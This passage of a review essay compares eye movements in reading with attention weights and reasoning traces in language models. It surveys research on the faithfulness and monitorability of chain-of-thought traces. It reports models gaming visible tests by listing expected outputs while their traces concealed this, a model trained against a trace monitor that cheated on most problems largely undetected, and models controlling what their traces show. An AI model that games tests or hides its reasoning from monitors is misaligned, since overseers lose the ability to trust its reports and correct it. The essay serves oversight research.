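Patching can also show that a reasoning prompt affects a model without showing that the model's trace is faithful. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), gave two small models school maths problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They separated the activations into features and copied some from the runs with examples into the runs without. In the larger model, with 2.8 billion parameters, this made the correct answer more likely. But features picked at random often worked better than those that differed most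 between the two runs, which suggests that the useful information was spread across many features. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of the worked examples, so they go too far in concluding that reasoning prompts make a model's reasoning more faithful.

### Whether information goes through the trace or around it

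A hint in the prompt can affect the answer directly or through the reasoning trace. To test the effect through the trace, Macar and colleagues took traces that were produced with a hint but never mentioned it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, adding the trace one sentence at a time. The more of the trace they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had shifted many small choices in the reasoning. For example, hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less.

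Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build a general definition of faithfulness on these two routes. On their account, a faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: someone who has only the trace can predict the answer.
- Completeness: once someone has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

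If a trace supports option A but the model answers B because of a hint that isn't in the trace, the trace is neither sufficient nor complete. If the trace supports B but the model would have answered B whatever it had written, the trace is sufficient but not necessary.

To measure sufficiency, they give the trace to another model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. They test completeness and necessity with both masks and gradients. One mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt. If the answer's probabilities hardly change, the trace seems complete. Another mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the trace, and a large change suggests that the trace is necessary. With gradients, they calculate what share of the answer's total sensitivity falls on the prompt and what share falls on the trace.

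The mask between the prompt and the answer leaves a hidden route open because the tokens in the trace can still attend to the prompt. Their activations can therefore carry information about a hint that the words don't mention, as the activations at the dots did for equations. If the answer stays the same under this mask, the necessary information reached the trace's positions, but a person may not be able to find it in the text.

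### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of faithfulness also needs testing, ideally on models whose computation researchers already know. Jia and colleagues used a weaker standard. They had four leading models judge whether each trace acknowledged the influence of a hint that had changed the answer to a science question. The judges found that Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and those of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen's traces as more faithful.

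The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures found a clear difference between the models in the right direction. The mask-based necessity measure also found a clear difference, but in the wrong direction. The mask-based completeness measure became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer. Reasoning models are often that certain, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures.

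This check can expose a bad measure, but passing it is weak evidence that a measure is good, because with only two models to rank, a worthless one would get the order right half the time. Acknowledging a hint is also not the same as being faithful, as Zaman and Srivastava argue. The gradient measure of necessity adds up sensitivity over all the tokens in the trace, so longer traces tend to score higher. If every token had the same effect and the prompt had 100 tokens, a 400-token trace would account for 80% of the total sensitivity and a 1,600-token trace for 94%, ignoring the answer's own tokens.

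A better test would set up the model so that researchers know how information reaches the answer. They could delete the prompt after the trace and recompute the activations from the trace's text alone. All the information would then have to pass through the words, so a measure of completeness should give a nearly perfect score. They could also train a model to answer from a hint while copying its trace from an unrelated problem. A measure of necessity should then give a score close to zero. A measure that failed either test would be unreliable, even if it ranked ordinary models plausibly.

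Jia and colleagues also used their account to change how models learn. In one experiment, models repaired faulty programs and got a reward for passing tests that they could see. They learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, their traces almost never showed this. In the most reliable alternative training method, only the positions in the trace contributed directly to what the model learned. Models trained this way also cheated, but their traces usually contained the list of outputs. This made the cheating easier to detect, although the programs were no better.

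### Faithfulness and monitorability

That experiment improved what an observer could detect. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a trace is faithful is a different question, and distinguishes four properties that need separate evidence.

| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the trace? | Access to the trace |
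| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation? | Probes and interventions on activations |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that produces the behaviour? | Patching that works on new cases |
| Monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect a particular behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |

In their first case study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether its analysis contained steps such as identifying a flaw. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own text, and simple classifiers that used only the words did about as well.

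They then removed the probe's direction from the activations while the model analysed the code again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. The difference was borderline (p = 0.051), and they couldn't compare the verdicts in 23 of the cases because at least one was unreadable. The direction may affect the verdict, but the study doesn't show that the trace as a whole is faithful.

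A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but it was right only 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions all stop at the first null character. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task wasn't impossible. But the researchers chose the test set to include many monitor errors, so the jury would probably do better on ordinary cases.

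In the second case study, the same DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions, and the prompt sometimes included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. In all 22 cases tested, GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether the claim had changed DeepSeek's answer. But GPT-5.4 had access to the correct answers, and in this set DeepSeek always chose either the professor's option or the right one. The result doesn't show that the trace helped, because checking only the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22.

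Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the professor's claim took effect. They copied activations from runs without the claim into runs with it, and measured how much of the right answer's lead over the professor's option came back:

restoration = (patched lead − lead with the claim) / (lead without the claim − lead with the claim)

If the lead was 3 without the claim, −1 with it and 1 after patching, then patching recovered 2 of the 4 points lost, a restoration of 0.5. The researchers compared restoration in cases where the claim had changed the answer with restoration in cases where it hadn't. Only one of seven tests, a broad search through layers and positions, found a location that seemed to matter more when the claim had changed the answer, and that result did not hold up in further tests. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or the tests may have missed it.

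The two case studies suggest that a result on one property of a trace, such as whether a monitor can use it, can leave another undecided, such as whether the trace is faithful. A monitor may fail because the trace is misleading or because the monitor is too weak to judge it, and it may succeed without using the trace. Neither study shows a faithful trace that a monitor failed to use, or an unfaithful one that a monitor used successfully.

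Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they claim, what material they examined, and whether they tested or assumed each link between the model, the trace, the answer and the monitor. They apply this to a university that wants to check whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. Their evidence supports using the monitor to flag influenced answers in cases like those tested, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. They never tested whether the answer depended on the stated reasoning. To do so, they suggest editing steps in the trace and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

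## Where the comparison with reading breaks down

The parallels between readers and language models invite an argument from one to the other:

1. Gaze is a useful though imperfect guide to what a reader is processing.
2. Attention weights and reasoning traces do for a model what gaze does for a reader.
3. A model leaves one record, as a reader does, so an analyst can't choose the version that fits a story.
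4. Training doesn't change how much the record reveals.
5. A link between record and processing that holds for one model will hold for the next, as it does for the next reader.
6. So attention weights and reasoning traces are useful though imperfect guides to what a model is processing.

Decades of experiments support the claim about gaze. The other four premises are false or only partly true. The conclusion may still be right for a particular model and task, but evidence about readers can't establish it.

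### What each signal does

A fixation controls what enters the visual system. A reader who looks at "steward" sees that word sharply and its neighbours less clearly.

Attention weights don't control which words enter a model, because every token of the prompt enters at the first layer whether or not any head attends to it. A weight is part of the computation and sets how much information a head passes from one position to another. A reader whose eyes never come near a long word has almost certainly missed it, but if one attention head gives the word no weight, other heads can still pass on information about it.

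A model's reasoning trace is output that becomes input for the text it generates next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the trace as a form of working memory. It is therefore more like the notes someone makes during long division, which can hold a number for later use, than like eye movements, which leave nothing on the page.

These differences affect what an experiment tests. Covering a word on the page keeps the reader from seeing it, but setting one head's weight on a word to zero blocks only one of the many routes by which the word can influence the model. Deleting the word from the prompt is closer to covering it. Editing a sentence in a trace is like altering someone's notes while they are working, which has no counterpart in eye-movement experiments.

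### One gaze and a thousand heads

A reader looks at one place at a time, but a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer produces 1,024 attention patterns for the same text. An analyst can search them for one that seems to make sense.

Suppose a model with 1,024 attention heads classifies a film review as negative, and each head has a 1% chance of giving its largest weight to the word "waste" for reasons unrelated to the classification. On average, about 10 heads will do so. An analyst who believes the model relied on "waste" can therefore produce a convincing heat map whether or not the model used the word.

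One protection is to choose the head on one set of reviews and test it on another. A head that stood out only by chance should favour the key word in about 1% of new reviews. If the chosen head does so in 60%, chance is not a plausible explanation, although only an intervention can show that the verdict depends on that head.

Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose between them, but the average can be hard to interpret. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured the average attention between prompt, trace and answer in two small models at different stages of training. Traces tended to reveal more about a model's behaviour when the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt. When the answer attended more to the trace, the trace often revealed less, so choosing a version of the model by this measure would often have meant choosing the one with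 less trustworthy traces. This may be partly because the test mostly used hints in the prompt.

Reading researchers also choose what to report, such as first fixations or gaze durations, but a few overlapping measures give them much less room to pick a convenient result than a thousand attention patterns give an analyst. Reasoning traces fall in between. A model writes one trace per answer, but the trace may have over a hundred sentences, and an analyst can quote the one that fits their interpretation.

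### What training does to a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace consists of claims, unlike a 240-millisecond fixation, and training can change those claims even if nobody intends it to. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that traces could become less informative if developers rewarded them for being short or looking good. They thought training on final answers could also have this effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the trace. Researchers have since measured some of these effects.

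Xiong and colleagues tracked their two models during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. At each stage, a monitor read the traces and judged whether a hint or similar influence had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor correctly identified, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identified. A monitor that identifies 80% of the affected answers and 90% of the unaffected ones scores 0.72.

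| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. Xiong and colleagues report that in 2025 Guan and colleagues found a similar rise, followed by a plateau or decline. The early gains in the table are probably too high, because each comes from the best version in the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make that version look better than the starting point. The effect also depended on the training data. Training the larger model on science made its traces much less informative about code problems.

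Rewarding short traces reduced monitorability more clearly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. Another model then scored the traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) defined both qualities in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Anwar and colleagues combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. On GPQA-Diamond, the average combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200.

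They then trained the shortened model to write more informative traces. For each question, the model wrote several traces and answers, and each trace earned a reward based on how much it helped to predict its own answer:

reward = ln(probability of the answer after its own trace / average probability of that answer after all the traces)

The reward is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability after its own trace and its average probability across traces. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If every trace makes the answer equally likely, the reward is zero. For longer answers, the log ratio is divided by the number of tokens. Training with this reward recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%.

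These changes are small on a 4-point scale, and the score doesn't measure faithfulness. A complete and readable argument would score 4 even if the model had reached its answer another way.

Length alone doesn't determine how informative a trace is. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average monitoring score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest the extra room encourages rambling.

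Training against a monitor did far more damage. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass programming tests that it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its traces. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After training for informative traces, the monitor caught 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. But the model also cheated less, on 26.6% of problems, so the two detection rates are based on different sets of programs. Part of the benefit came from the drop in cheating rather than from more open traces.

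Rewarding faithfulness directly has worked less well. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for depending on the reasoning made no measurable difference. The model could earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever the text said. Three training runs with the same reward differed more from each other than runs with different rewards did, so comparing single runs would have been misleading. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made reasoning less faithful in models that combine images and text. When the researchers rewarded answers only if the reasoning supported them, the models learned shortcuts.

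Some developers have rewarded traces by accident. OpenAI found that in some training runs for released models, the models that graded answers also had access to the traces. It found no clear sign that this made the traces less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A little pressure on traces may therefore do little harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

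### Whether a link carries over to the next model

The size of the fovea and the time needed to prepare a saccade don't change from one year's participants to the next. Some links between gaze and processing also seem to hold across tasks. In *The Influence of Content Meaningfulness on Eye Movements across Tasks*, 40 people read short texts and looked at pictures of scenes. The researchers made some of these meaningless by turning letters into blocks or distorting objects.

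| | Reading | Viewing scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixation, meaningful | 206 ms | 284 ms |
| Average fixation, meaningless | 255 ms | 307 ms |
| Change in the centre of the distribution | +9 ms | −3 ms |
| Change in its tail of long fixations | +35 ms | +30 ms |

Removing the meaning mainly lengthened fixations that were already long, and by about the same amount in both tasks. The researchers conclude that the same mechanism controls the eyes in both. But different mechanisms could produce similar numbers, as they do in E-Z Reader and SWIFT, two models of eye movements in reading. The link between eye movements and mental processing isn't completely fixed in people either, since it weakens when their minds wander and may depend on practice.

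In language models, the link between a reasoning trace and the hidden computation can change with a single release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of monitoring tests. For most trace lengths, a monitor given only the prompt and the trace was worse at judging Astra's behaviour than Sol's. The main reason was that Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed for longer traces. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at judging traces like its own.

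Shorter traces can lower a monitor's overall catch rate even if its catch rate at each trace length stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hint-influenced answers when the trace is long and 40% when it is short. If the old model writes long traces 90% of the time, the monitor catches 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If the new model writes long traces only half the time, the monitor catches 60%. Anyone relying on the old figure would expect it to miss 24% of cases, but it would miss 40%.

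In some tests, the gap remained even for long traces. When a health prompt included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Correcting for trace length would not fix this. However, Astra's actions and final answers revealed more than Sol's, so a monitor that read only those did better with Astra, the new model.

Astra can also control the form of its traces much better than Sol, for example by avoiding certain words when instructed to. It succeeded in 60.9% of traces of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that directly grading traces did not cause this, and is still investigating what did. Changes in design are a further risk. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes a token, but OpenAI doubts that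 architecture explains the increase in control.

Even two models that go through the same training can differ. As Xiong and colleagues' smaller model got better at solving problems, its maths traces became more informative, but the larger model's traces tended to become less informative. A test on one model is therefore a reason to expect a similar result in a closely related model, but researchers still need to test that model too.

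### What researchers can do only with models

Models also have advantages as research subjects. A person can read a sentence for the first time only once, so reading researchers usually compare averages across different sentences or people. They infer the processing from behaviour, sometimes with brain recordings. With an open-weight model, researchers can record every activation, change one, and run the same prompt again with no memory of the first run.

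Rerunning a model still doesn't answer every question about cause and effect. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers how well a monitor detects answers caused by a hint. Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, a run with the hint and a run without it are separate samples. If the model gives the hinted answer in the run with the hint, researchers can't tell whether it would have given the same answer without it.

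Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. At least 40 of the 60 answers must then be due to the hint. The monitor flags 30 of the 60. If all 30 flags fall on those 40 answers, it detects 75% of the answers that the hint caused. If 20 of the flags fall on answers that the model would have given anyway, it detects only 10 of the 40, or 25%. In general,

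(D + R − 1) / R ≤ detection rate for caused answers ≤ D / R, where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here D is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. More runs make the estimates more precise, but they don't close the gap between the limits. The limits meet if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so researchers can narrow the gap by choosing hints for answers that the model would otherwise rarely give.

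Fu and colleagues also trained models to describe the influence of hints in their traces. They used examples written by a copy of the model that had extra guidance, rewards from models that judged the traces, and feedback from a better-informed copy on the model's own attempts. All three methods generally raised the scores based on both the upper and lower limits. In one case, however, the upper-limit score rose by 12 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6, so a researcher who reported only the upper limit would have claimed an improvement that may not exist.

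### A transformer built to imitate reading

In *FBS*, Tongxi Wang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, mechanisms inspired by preview and skipping in human reading. One component predicts several tokens ahead and feeds a summary of those predictions into the current step. Another groups tokens into phrases. A third controls whether each layer runs or passes the activation on unchanged.

On average, the model skipped 36% of its layers while generating text, mostly in the middle of the stack. This cut the time for a standard response from 760 to 532 milliseconds, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 55.1% to 56.6%. The model looked further ahead in news stories than in maths problems, much as a reader skims easy text.

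The preview and skipping mechanisms in FBS differ from their human counterparts. A reader's preview of "cottage" contains information from the page, so replacing the word with "fdiuekl" changes the preview. The preview in FBS comes from the model's own predictions given the text so far, much as a reader might guess "cottage" from "They rented a small", so the same replacement would have no effect until the model reached the word. A reader who skips a word never looks directly at it, whereas FBS still processes skipped tokens, but through fewer layers.

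Wang presents the reading analogy as engineering inspiration, not as a validated model of human reading. FBS also can't show that ordinary language models read as people do, because its preview and skipping were built in. It does less work on easy text partly because it is rewarded for saving computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides better evidence of a parallel, because it had a rhyme ready at the line break even though nobody had built a separate look-ahead component into it.

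### Which lessons depend on human vision

If a reader could see the whole page equally sharply and move their eyes instantly, they would have little reason to look at each word in turn, so their gaze would reveal much less about reading. A model can likewise attend to any earlier token equally clearly, so a low attention weight can't mean that the token was too blurred to use.

Several findings, including the short reach of preview, the skipping of short words and the shortage of time within one fixation, depend at least partly on those limits. They give no reason to expect a model's early processing to stop one word ahead, or its delayed processing to show up at the next token.

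Other lessons would still apply to the imaginary reader. Masks and unnatural replacement sentences would still have effects of their own. Researchers would still need a baseline, like the simulated readers with no knowledge of language, to know what a measure would show if the proposed link did not exist. They would also need one for an attention head picked from a thousand, or a monitoring score from the best of many versions of a model. These problems would arise with any visible signal, because they come from using one thing as evidence of another.
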